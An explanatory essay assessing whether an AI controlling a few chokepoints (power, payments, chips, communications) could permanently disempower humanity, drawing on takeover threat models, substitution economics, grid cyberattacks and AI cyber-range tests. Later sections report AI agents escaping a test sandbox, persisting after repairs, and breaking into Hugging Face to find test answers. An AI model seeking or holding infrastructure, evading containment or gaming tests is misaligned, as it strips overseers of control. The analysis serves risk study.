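# Would control of a few critical chokepoints be enough to disempower humanity?

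## The claim, its premises and what disempowerment means

The chokepoint claim is that an artificial intelligence could leave humanity without power over its own future by taking and keeping control of a few things that nearly all joint human activity passes through, such as chip supply, electricity, payments and communications. People would then be unable to act against it, even though nobody ruled them. The claim is usually made about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. The more familiar worry is that such a system might conquer the world or kill everyone, which would require it to do much more than control these chokepoints.

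Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, summarises the standard argument for why an AI system would seek control of any of these chokepoints. Developers will probably build or train some systems to choose actions that promote a goal. Money, computing power and energy help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them. Nobody yet has a reliable way of making sure that the goal is one people would endorse. Bales, a philosopher, doesn't find this argument conclusive, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. He grants the point in order to ask a question he thinks others have neglected, which is whether humans would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. They wouldn't necessarily, since a researcher who cures a cancer becomes more powerful and so do her patients. The chokepoint claim is one attempt to show how AI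 systems gaining power would lead to humans losing it.

### World domination and the thresholds below it

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. The machine might be barely noticeable in daily life, since Bostrom imagines it as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", a more limited role than governing.

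His other term, decisive strategic advantage, means a level of technological and other advantages that would let an AI achieve complete world domination. Kaj Sotala thought it a mistake to study only that case. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, he points out that where several AI projects exist, a system that waits until it is sure of winning may lose to another that moved first, so it may act while its chances are still poor. A system may also want only enough room to act on its own and fend off stronger systems, rather than world domination. He therefore defined a lower threshold, major strategic advantage, as a level of advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", meaning a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths.

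The chokepoint claim falls awkwardly between the two. Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths measures harm, which is different from loss of control. An AI could cause a disaster on that scale and be switched off a week later, or it could, in principle, control a few vital systems for a century and kill few people. The threshold is useful for judging how soon an AI might become dangerous, but not for deciding when people have lost their power.

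### The argument in five premises

A chokepoint is a point that most of a needed input passes through and that people cannot quickly replace. Suppose an island community has relied on imported fuel for two generations. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Dependence: people can act together only with a few inputs. The islanders' boats, water pumps and radio all run on imported diesel.
2. Concentration: those inputs pass through few points. Every tanker unloads at the same harbour.
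3. Control: an AI could take those points and keep them. An intruder occupies the harbour, works the pumps and beats off every attempt to get it back.
4. No timely workaround: people could not replace them soon enough. The tanks hold fuel for two months, and a second landing place would take a year to build.
5. Sufficiency: people so deprived are disempowered, though nobody governs them. The intruder leaves the school and the courts alone, but the islanders can no longer do anything that the intruder opposes.

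The usual historical example of a similar arrangement is sixteenth-century Portuguese control of Asian sea lanes from scattered forts. The argument is demanding because its first four premises must all be true of the same inputs at the same time. Firewood may be vital, but it grows in too many places for anyone to control the supply. A product made in only one factory in the world gives whoever controls it no leverage if people can do without it for five years.

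AI itself may become one of the inputs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a stage at which removing AI from essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take back command. That would strengthen both the premise about dependence and the premise about workarounds. It would also make control easier to gain, since people would have handed the systems over, as MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) argues they will. These forecasts are based on commercial incentives. In many trades, firms that automate do outcompete firms that don't, but that doesn't show that all of them will get rid of their manual controls.

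### Infrastructure, compute and a safe base

Two well-known treatments of AI takeover bear on the control premise, and neither is quite an argument about chokepoints.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists the things that a power-seeking AI might draw on. Computing power ("compute") would let it run more copies of itself, run them faster, or train new systems. Automated infrastructure, which for Carlsmith includes factories, laboratories, vehicles, weapons and electrical grids, would be easier for it to control than infrastructure that needs human workers, so the more people automate, the more there is to take. He also lists:

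- money
- human labour, whether paid, persuaded or coerced
- social influence
- hacking and secrecy
- new technology, and improvement of the system's own abilities
- coordination among copies
- destructive capacity.

In most of this list, infrastructure is something for the AI to use. Carlsmith mentions depriving people of it only under destructive capacity, through attacks on food, water, air and energy, or mere indifference to them.

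Carlsmith drew up the list partly to show how many obstacles an AI seeking power would face. He considers getting and keeping power a good deal harder than seeking it. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and some research has to wait for physical experiments. A system that outperforms the best individual worker may still lose to a well-equipped organisation, particularly one with rival AIs (AI systems under human direction that could oppose it).

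Holden Karnofsky considers a harsher outcome in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He argues that they would not need superhuman intelligence for this, because the computers used to train one human-level system could then run a huge number of copies of it. Suppose that training the first such system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The training computers could then supply 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky took these rough inputs from a forecasting model rather than from any existing machine.

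People could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers stand, so numbers alone would not protect the AIs. Karnofsky therefore imagines them having an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories safe from shutdown. He thinks a fairly modest site might be enough. Once it had enough destructive power, people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. From there the AIs might overpower human armies, or get far enough into the world's computer systems to disable or control most other people's equipment. The second possibility is close to the chokepoint claim, but much of Karnofsky's conclusion depends on his assumption that AIs all over the world coordinate against people.

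The chokepoint claim requires less force than this, but it still requires the safe base. An AI can't keep control of a harbour, a grid or anything else if people can shut down its servers by cutting the power. Compute matters both because the AI runs on it and because the AI would want to keep it from rivals.

### What people can still do

Disempowerment here means the lasting loss of people's ability to decide their own future, or to recover that ability, whether or not anyone rules them. A nation under a bad government is not disempowered if it still has the means to replace that government. Conversely, Carlsmith remarks that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human or human institution rules the world.

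Disempowerment is also distinct from extinction and collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints. In human extinction, no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity has lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and has no realistic means of regaining it, though people may still be numerous and well fed. These endpoints can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. For example, a catastrophe might kill a vast number of people and still leave the survivors with a clear route to recovery.

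Bales instead distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is when another party has illegitimate power over people; incapacitation is when people lose the capacity to build decent lives, for example by getting food and shelter or forming social ties; and disenfranchisement is when humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation. Cutting off electricity or payments incapacitates people first, but disempowerment as defined above is closer to disenfranchisement. The sufficiency premise therefore requires that incapacitation lead to disenfranchisement, and the two don't always occur together. A monastery without electricity may be quite content, and a rich country might have no say in anything that matters. But both could also happen at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an extreme case in which, without anyone having to seize anything, people struggle to meet basic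 needs inside a wealthy economy because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains that humans live on.

Permanence is what gives the word its weight. Societies have come back from occupations, famines and long interruptions of normal government, and while a way back exists, the future is still theirs to decide. Sienicki and Sienicki separate two quantities that are easy to run together. One is the degree of effective influence people have at a given time, written H(t), on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is

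Q = P(people avoid permanent loss of agency | F),

where F is some hazardous process involving AI. A month without power might push H close to zero and barely touch Q. A slow transfer of decisions to machines might leave H looking comfortable for years while Q fell. The scale for H is conceptual shorthand and nobody has calibrated it. Even so, the distinction puts the burden of proof in the right place. It is easy to show that losing a chokepoint would hurt. The chokepoint claim also needs a reason why the loss would outlast every attempt to repair it, and a failure to recover by some particular date is not such a reason.

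### Three cases

A year-long blackout across a continent would not count as disempowerment if no one were behind it. It might well pass Sotala's figure of ten million deaths, and governments could do very little while it lasted, but engineers would rebuild unopposed and the survivors would decide what to do next. Sienicki and Sienicki say explicitly that a finite interruption of control is insufficient. If society never recovered, "irreversible collapse" would be the better name. If an AI undid each repair, the first month would be no different, but the AI would keep the blackout going, which could make it a case of disempowerment.

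An AI that forbids only the building of rival AIs, and leaves farming, trade and elections alone, is harder to classify. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats forcibly stopping all other AI programmes, by threat or by war, as one use of a decisive strategic advantage. Yet people might barely notice the ban in daily life. Bales observes that an AI might remove humanity as a threat just by restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already restrict what individuals may own, and that this need not incapacitate anyone very much. Bostrom's nearly invisible singleton could be an enforcer of this kind.

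This case counts as disempowerment under the definition used here, provided that people cannot lift the ban. Sienicki and Sienicki's concept of meaningful agency includes the practical ability to revise the arrangements that govern AI, and people under this ban have lost that ability. To make the ban last, the AI would also have to block every other way of ending it, including cutting off the AI's power and rewriting its software. Otherwise people could end the ban when they chose, and they would not be disempowered. Existing restrictions on dangerous technology differ because the governments that agreed to them can also repeal them. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction, allowing that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right if people choose it knowingly and no AI forces it on them.

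The remaining case is a population that is able to revolt but deterred from doing so. On a view that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, one party can dominate another simply by being able to control it, whether or not it ever does. By that standard the deterred population is already dominated, but disempowerment requires more. Large states leave many small ones alone because attacking them would do the large states too much harm, and this doesn't disempower the large states, since they aren't giving up their own future. So it matters what people would be trying to recover and what they would suffer in the attempt. If a revolt would succeed but put them through one hard winter, they still have the ability to recover and are choosing not to use it, so they are not disempowered. They are disempowered if a revolt would leave most of them without food and the threat is credible and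 stays credible, because revolt is then physically possible but not a realistic route to recovery. It is unclear exactly where the line falls between these two cases. A threat can also weaken as people stockpile supplies, so here too it takes a separate argument to show that the disempowerment would be permanent.

### Poor but not powerless

The obvious objection to the sufficiency premise is that people without a grid or a banking system can still farm, repair machines, barter, hold meetings and fight. They would be poor and many might die, but they would not be powerless. On extinction, Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that populations are dispersed and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and that some ability to adapt may survive the loss of modern institutions. Bales's distinction also supports the objection, because an AI gaining power does not by itself mean that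 anyone else loses it.

The reply is that communities able to support themselves may still be unable to remove the AI. A village that grows its own food and runs a generator may have no way to reach a guarded data centre on another continent, or to agree on a plan with ten thousand other villages. Similarly, chimpanzees forage, raise their young and form alliances, but this has little effect on what humans decide about the forest.

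That seems right, but the comparison with chimpanzees supports less than it appears to. Chimpanzees did not build the species that displaced them, and they have never run infrastructure such as power stations. Carlsmith, who uses the comparison, calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight", and he notes that the world's infrastructure suits human users best. People who can repair things locally can, given years, rebuild on a larger scale. The sufficiency premise therefore requires that local capacity is too weak to remove the AI now and stays too weak.

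Whether it would stay short depends a good deal on whether the AI is self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and reproduce its hardware and power supply without human labour. If the AI is self-sufficient, Bales argues, it may have little to gain from people's work and little to fear from their anger, and so less reason to suppress them. If it isn't, it needs the people it has cut off to keep its machines running, and they can refuse.

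## What makes something a chokepoint

Governments already use chokepoints against one another, and much of the theory of chokepoints comes from studying how they do it. In the best-known account, *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman explain how networks that businesses built for efficiency gave a few states the power to coerce others. Their account is mostly relevant to the premises about concentration and control. Evaluating the premise about workarounds also requires some economics, which Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 tested unusually well.

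### Hubs, and authority over them

Farrell and Newman begin with the shape of networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them, and a hub is a node with far more ties than most. Hubs form without anyone planning them, because newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections, and many services become more useful as more people join. Central members also learn more than others do, which is another reason to link to them. Established hubs are hard to displace, because a challenger has to offer something better and also persuade many users to move together.

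The history of SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions, shows how a service can become a chokepoint. In the 1970s an American bank, later renamed Citibank, was developing its own messaging system. Other banks worried about depending on a competitor, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did, and hardly any large bank could manage without it.

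Farrell and Newman add two conditions, because a hub is of little use to a state that can't control it. The state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it direct the hub's owners. A state that meets both conditions may be able to cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it (the chokepoint effect), and to learn from what passes through it (the panopticon effect). The United States, acting with its allies, could use both effects in international finance. It could also gather enormous amounts of information from internet companies, but it lacked the legal means to make them cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests.

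A misaligned AI would have no jurisdiction, so it could not order a bank to refuse a customer and expect the bank to obey, as a government can. It would need technical or physical control of the hub, or people willing to run the hub for it. Gathering information would be easier, since an AI that handles a company's orders and messages can already read them.

Drezner points out in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that networks are also harder to leave than single suppliers. A country that relies on one trading partner can look for another, but there may be no second network to join. He also notes that many networks existed for years before anyone saw how to use them for coercion, and that this probably reassured the eventual targets. People could be falsely reassured in the same way by an AI system that had run a hub reliably for ten years, and they would have little reason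 to pay for an alternative.

Farrell and Newman expected other states to respond to American coercion by isolating themselves, building different networks or turning the same methods on the United States. The last has now happened. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) describes China's hold over rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz early in its 2026 war with the United States and Israel. Iran hit a few ships with cheap drones and missiles, and other tankers then stayed away, so it did not have to block the strait physically. Tankers carrying Iranian oil still sailed through. Farrell and Newman had given oil as an example of a market with no single point of control. Buyers can choose among many sellers, but sellers inside the Gulf have no other way out by sea.

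### Why concentration is not enough

Fishman gives three criteria for a chokepoint: one country or a close alliance has a near monopoly, buyers can't find substitutes in the short term, and cutting off supply hurts the target far more than it hurts whoever does it. The dollar easily meets these criteria, since nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions involve it. American tariffs do not, because the United States buys only about 13% of the world's imports and an excluded exporter can sell to other countries.

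The supply of medical masks was concentrated, but it lacked the other features of a chokepoint. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and American producers met less than a tenth of demand. When China kept its masks for its own people, American shops ran out, and health authorities discouraged the public from wearing masks so that doctors and nurses would have enough. By the summer masks were plentiful, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, which filter fine particles. Production could grow this quickly because mask factories are cheap and simple, whereas a rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to reach production.

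The Strait of Hormuz normally carries about 20% of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas, far from a monopoly, yet its closure raised energy prices sharply. Market share is therefore a rough guide at best to whether something is a chokepoint. How much of the missing supply other producers can replace, and how soon, matters more.

Fishman's remaining criterion, unequal pain, requires that a cutoff hurt the target more than the coercer, and it has to be applied carefully when the coercer is an AI. China gives up export revenue when it withholds rare earths, and Iran needs buyers for its oil. An AI might lose nothing by withholding food or masks, but it would lose a great deal by shutting down power stations that supply its own servers, unless it could keep those servers running separately.

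### Buffer time and workaround time

An input is a chokepoint if its workaround time is longer than its buffer time. Buffer time is how long people can last on stocks and reserves after the input stops. Workaround time is how long they need to get an adequate replacement running or learn to do without. When a chokepoint is cut off, harm begins once the reserves run out, and its size depends on how much people can still do until the workaround is ready.

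The island from the previous section can supply the numbers. Suppose it normally burns 100 barrels of diesel a day and its tanks hold 6,000 barrels, enough for 60 days. A second landing place will take 365 days to build. Meanwhile small boats can bring 30 barrels a day onto a beach. If S is the stock, c the daily consumption and s the supply that still arrives, then

buffer time = S / (c − s).

At normal consumption the tanks last 6,000 / (100 − 30), or about 86 days. For the remaining 279 days the islanders have only the 30 barrels a day that the boats bring. If they ration themselves to 46 barrels a day from the start, the tanks last 6,000 / (46 − 30) = 375 days, slightly longer than the building work takes.

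Rationing leaves the islanders' total diesel shortfall over the year roughly the same, but makes the worst day less severe. If the water pumps, the radio and a few fishing boats need 40 barrels between them, rationing keeps the island from falling below that level, as it otherwise would for nine months. The islanders are much poorer for a year but can still hold meetings and finish the new landing place.

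If the intruder in the harbour also stops the small boats, the islanders can burn at most about 16 barrels a day (6,000 / 365) and still last the year, which isn't enough for the pumps, the radio and the boats. They have lost the partial supply that made losing the harbour bearable, though the harbour itself is no more important than before.

### Substitution in numbers

People who lose part of their supply of an input also adapt by using less of it and more of other things. Economists measure how easily they do this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If gas becomes 1% more expensive relative to other inputs, and firms respond by using 0.1% less gas relative to those inputs, σ is 0.1. If σ is 0, nothing can replace gas, and firms need it in a fixed proportion to their other inputs.

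Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use a standard equation for this, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function with two inputs:

Y = [α^(1/σ) · G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is the country's output, G is gas, X is all other inputs, such as labour and machinery, and α is the weight of gas in production. They set α at 1%, roughly the share of natural gas in German national spending before the crisis. When σ is 0, the equation reduces to Y = min{G/α, X/(1−α)}, so the scarcer input limits output. When σ is 1, output is proportional to G^α · X^(1−α), and an input with a small weight hardly matters.

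The table gives the loss of output for three sizes of cut. Moll and colleagues report the results for a 20% cut at elasticities of 0, 0.05 and 1. The other figures follow from the same equation with the same α.

| Elasticity σ | 20% less gas | 41% less gas | 80% less gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 8% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Moll and colleagues emphasise how much the loss from a 20% cut shrinks as soon as σ rises a little above zero. A little flexibility has this large an effect because gas is such a small part of production. The loss also depends on the weight of gas in production, and with α at 2%, the loss at σ = 0.05 would be 4.5% instead of 2.7%. But in the columns for larger cuts, the easy savings run out at low elasticities, and output then falls almost in proportion to the input.

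The elasticity rises with time. A glassmaker that can't switch its furnace from gas to oil overnight may manage it in a few months. The elasticity is also higher for a whole economy than for a single factory. A chemical firm may be unable to make ammonia without gas, but its customers can import ammonia.

### Germany without Russian gas

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. On 7 March, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast what would happen if the Russian gas stopped. It assumed that other suppliers could add only 5% of German consumption over the next year and that burning more coal for electricity would free up almost another 20%, leaving a shortfall of about 30%. With the elasticity of substitution (σ) set cautiously at 0.1, it estimated the cost at 2.2%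 of gross domestic product (GDP). A more detailed model with many industries and countries gave only 0.2–0.3%, and the paper's published range was 0.5–3%.

The same shortfall would have cut output by 30% with no substitution. Bachmann and colleagues called that assumption implausible even in the short run, but many people in industry reasoned similarly, fearing that less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cut-off could destroy the country's prosperity, and the chancellor called such use of mathematical models irresponsible. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6–12%.

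Russia sharply reduced gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. Moll and colleagues compared the nine months to March 2023 with the same months of earlier years. Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its previous consumption. Extra imports from other countries, many of them through neighbours' ports and pipelines, made up 33 percentage points of that loss, although some gas also went into storage. Consumption fell by 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less.

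GDP shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Output fell by close to 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, but only slightly in the rest of industry. Without any substitution, total industrial production should have dropped by about 26%.

This is strong evidence against the no-substitution forecast, and somewhat weaker evidence for the range that Bachmann and colleagues gave. Moll and Schularick helped write the Bachmann forecast, so they were assessing their own work, and they acknowledge that actual GDP isn't directly comparable with a prediction of the extra damage a cut-off would do on top of other problems. GDP also misses some of the harm, such as the fall in German real wages in 2022, which was larger than in any year since 1950.

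Germany's buffer time comfortably exceeded its workaround time. Its gas stores were still about 65% full when the heating season ended. Moll and colleagues calculate that if Russian gas had stopped in late March 2022, five months before it did, the stores would have ended the winter about 25% full, assuming the same consumption. The Russian supply was highly concentrated and Germany could not quickly replace all of it, but it could replace enough before its stores ran down.

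### Rare earths in 2010 and 2025

China held back rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a diplomatic dispute. Japanese manufacturers cut their use of the metals, and Japan helped finance mining in Australia. The Bachmann group cites this embargo as a historical example of people finding substitutes under pressure, and Drezner says the embargo weakened China's ability to coerce in the long term.

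Japan's effort to find new suppliers succeeded slowly. The interruption lasted only a couple of months, but new mines and refineries took years to deliver, so the new suppliers did little to relieve that cut-off and instead protected Japan against a later one. The rest of the world did not follow Japan's example, and according to Fishman, China still refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths.

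In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within two months, some car plants had stopped for lack of parts. Buyers applied for licences and governments negotiated because no other supplier was large enough. In early 2026, the United States gathered ministers from more than 50 countries to try to break China's monopoly. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said this could take two years. That is optimistic, since a typical mine takes nine years to develop.

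The stakes were also very unequal. Fishman reports that China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024, while researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cut American GDP by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. That estimate is for a single disruption, and the loss would shrink as manufacturers redesigned their products. Even so, rare earths fit the definition of a chokepoint far better than Russian gas did. But control of rare earths alone wouldn't come close to disempowering anyone, because a country without enough magnets would still have its farms, courts and most of its army, and could build refineries during the years of shortage.

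### What the substitutions relied on

Germany's experience seems to support the hopeful view that people nearly always find a way around a chokepoint. *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, credits the price system and describes a price as "a signal wrapped up in an incentive". Gas rose from about 1% of German national spending to about 4%, which gave everyone who paid for it a reason to look for savings. The post adds that the government did well at finding new supplies and building reserves.

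The forecast also depended on these conditions. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, observes that such predictions assume price signals and incentives stay in place, and that there are plenty of examples of bad policy. Bachmann and colleagues likewise assumed that governments would support demand and that central banks would keep inflation expectations under control. The elasticity that Germany showed in 2022 therefore reflects a country whose banks, ports, telephones and ministries were all working, rather than a physical property of gas.

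Russia tried to make adaptation harder. From the summer of 2021, its gas company, Gazprom, kept the storage sites it controlled in Germany, including the country's largest, almost empty. This shortened Germany's buffer time before anyone had noticed a crisis. But Russia could not stop Norwegian gas, turn back American tankers or freeze the accounts of people who bought gas from either country.

An AI that held several chokepoints might be able to do all of that. If payments failed, prices could no longer guide anyone. If freight failed, imports could not replace what was missing, and if communications failed too, governments would struggle to ration what was left. The AI could also use the systems it ran to watch for workarounds and block the promising ones. Without extra imports or gas from storage, Germany would have had to do without 41% of its gas instead of 20%. In the simple CES model,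 that raises the loss from 2.7% to about 25% of output at an elasticity of 0.05, and from 0.7% to about 8% at 0.1. The model leaves out a good deal and these are not forecasts, but they suggest that blocking the imports would have turned a mild shock into a severe one.

This scenario requires the AI to take and keep all of these points at once, each with its own defenders, which makes it more frightening but less likely. Governments can also direct substitution without relying on prices, as they did in both world wars by rationing goods and telling factories what to make. And some workarounds would be much easier for an AI to block than others. A liquefied-gas terminal or a refinery is large, slow to build and easy to find, but a household that turns down its heating or a workshop that changes its recipe doesn't depend on a chokepoint. Moll and colleagues collected thirty-six examples of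 German households and firms adapting. Savings of this kind would survive a hostile AI better than imports would, though in Germany they covered the smaller part of the gap.

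## Breaking, seizing and holding infrastructure

Russia could cut off its own gas because it already controlled the wells and pipelines. A misaligned AI would start with neither, so the control premise requires it to seize other people's infrastructure and then hold it.

Suppose the intruder on the island sinks a barge in the harbour mouth. No tanker can get in, so neither the islanders nor the intruder can get more diesel. Breaking a system this way achieves denial, which means stopping an input from reaching people without being able to run the system that supplies it. If the intruder instead gets into the pump room and works the valves for an afternoon, it has seized the controls. It holds the harbour only if it can keep unloading tankers and deciding who gets the fuel while the islanders try to take the harbour back.

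Holding infrastructure is harder than breaking it, because an attacker has to succeed every day rather than once, and also has to find fuel, spare parts and someone who knows the machinery. Holding is more useful, though, since an intruder who runs the harbour can keep its own generator going, reward islanders who cooperate and cut off those who don't. Breaking something repeatedly is easier than holding it. An intruder that sinks another barge whenever the islanders clear the channel can deny them fuel for as long as it has barges, but if the intruder also runs on diesel, it will run out of fuel too.

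### Attacks on electricity and heat

On 23 December 2015, attackers got into the computer systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened the circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to CyOTE (2025), an American programme that studies attacks on industrial equipment. The attackers had briefly seized the controls. CISA's *IR-ALERT-H-16-056-01*, a US government alert, reports that several people outside the companies operated the breakers remotely, and that the three attacks came within 30 minutes of one another.

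The companies soon took the controls back. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) records that at Kyivoblenergo, one of the three, 30 substations went off at about 3:35 in the afternoon and stayed off for three hours. The operators switched to manual mode, and *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case study from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, says staff had to go to the substations and restore them by hand. The attackers may have begun preparing as early as May 2014, about nineteen months before an outage that lasted only a few hours. Repairing the control systems took longer than restoring the supply, and all three companies were still working under constraints when CISA issued its alert in February 2016.

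The attack is good evidence that outsiders can seize a grid's controls and that a prepared staff can take them back. It is weaker evidence that nobody could keep control of a grid, because the attackers may not have tried. CCDCOE considers their purpose unknown and thinks they were most likely running a test. The quick recovery also depended on the grid's equipment still working. In Ukraine's much longer wartime blackouts, missiles and drones had destroyed equipment.

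Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, cyberattacks hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, concluded that the aim was purely destructive and compared the attacks to arson. The attackers damaged control equipment, and facilities and grid operators could no longer monitor or control one another's systems, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. But a wind farm can keep generating for a while without being monitored from the control centre, and *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that electricity and heat kept flowing.

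CERT Polska (2026) revealed only in August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months, that the same campaign had targeted a second heat and power plant. Public records of such attacks are therefore incomplete, and some attackers may have got further than anyone has disclosed. But in both these cases the attackers broke equipment or briefly misused it, and neither group ran a power station for its own purposes.

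### AI break-ins by late 2026

People carried out the attack in Ukraine, and Polish investigators blamed the one in Poland on a group linked to Russian intelligence. The most careful public tests of what AI systems can do by themselves come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It builds simulated computer networks with known weaknesses, called cyber ranges, and tells a model to attack them.

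One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over fully, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the other range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could handle industrial equipment.

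That gap closed within weeks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models beat that trend. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the 32 steps of "The Last Ones". Models that anyone can download were about seven months behind the leading models on this range.

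These networks had no security staff or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI repeated this caveat in July. "Cooling Tower" is also a simulation, with no real boiler or crew. The results are strong evidence that AI systems can seize control of weakly protected networks, but almost no evidence about whether they can keep it, because each run ends once the model has taken over the network.

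Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did have defenders when AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, with reduced safeguards, on computers that it meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents, which were copies of the models each working on a task, got online, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to test problems they couldn't solve. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the events at OpenAI's request. Their 91-page analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

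Over a weekend the agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They could probably have done a lot of damage. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the site's public models and datasets. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

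Hugging Face removed the agents before it knew whose they were. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and announced the intrusion on 16 July. It had used AI to spot the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The safety rules on commercial models blocked the attack data because they didn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company used an open model on its own servers. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI later asked for the credentials to be revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so and that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

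The agents kept their access inside OpenAI for longer. They first reached the internet in late May. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service they were using, but the agents got online through it again on 8 July, the day it was ready. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. This is about as close as AI systems have publicly come to holding anything, and it is a worrying sign that even a good repair may not end an intrusion. Yet the agents lasted so long mainly because nobody in charge understood what they were doing. An internal team had noticed some of the activity in May, but the leaders who handled the July repair didn't know how far it went. The agents also ran on OpenAI's own computers, and the company began to stop the runs on the day a security alert exposed them.

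An AI could stay hidden in a power company's systems in much the same way, perhaps for years. But cutting off people's power would reveal it, and it would then need some protection other than hiding. Neither AISI's tests nor the July break-in showed an AI with such protection. The agents also never controlled physical equipment.

### Control that people hand over

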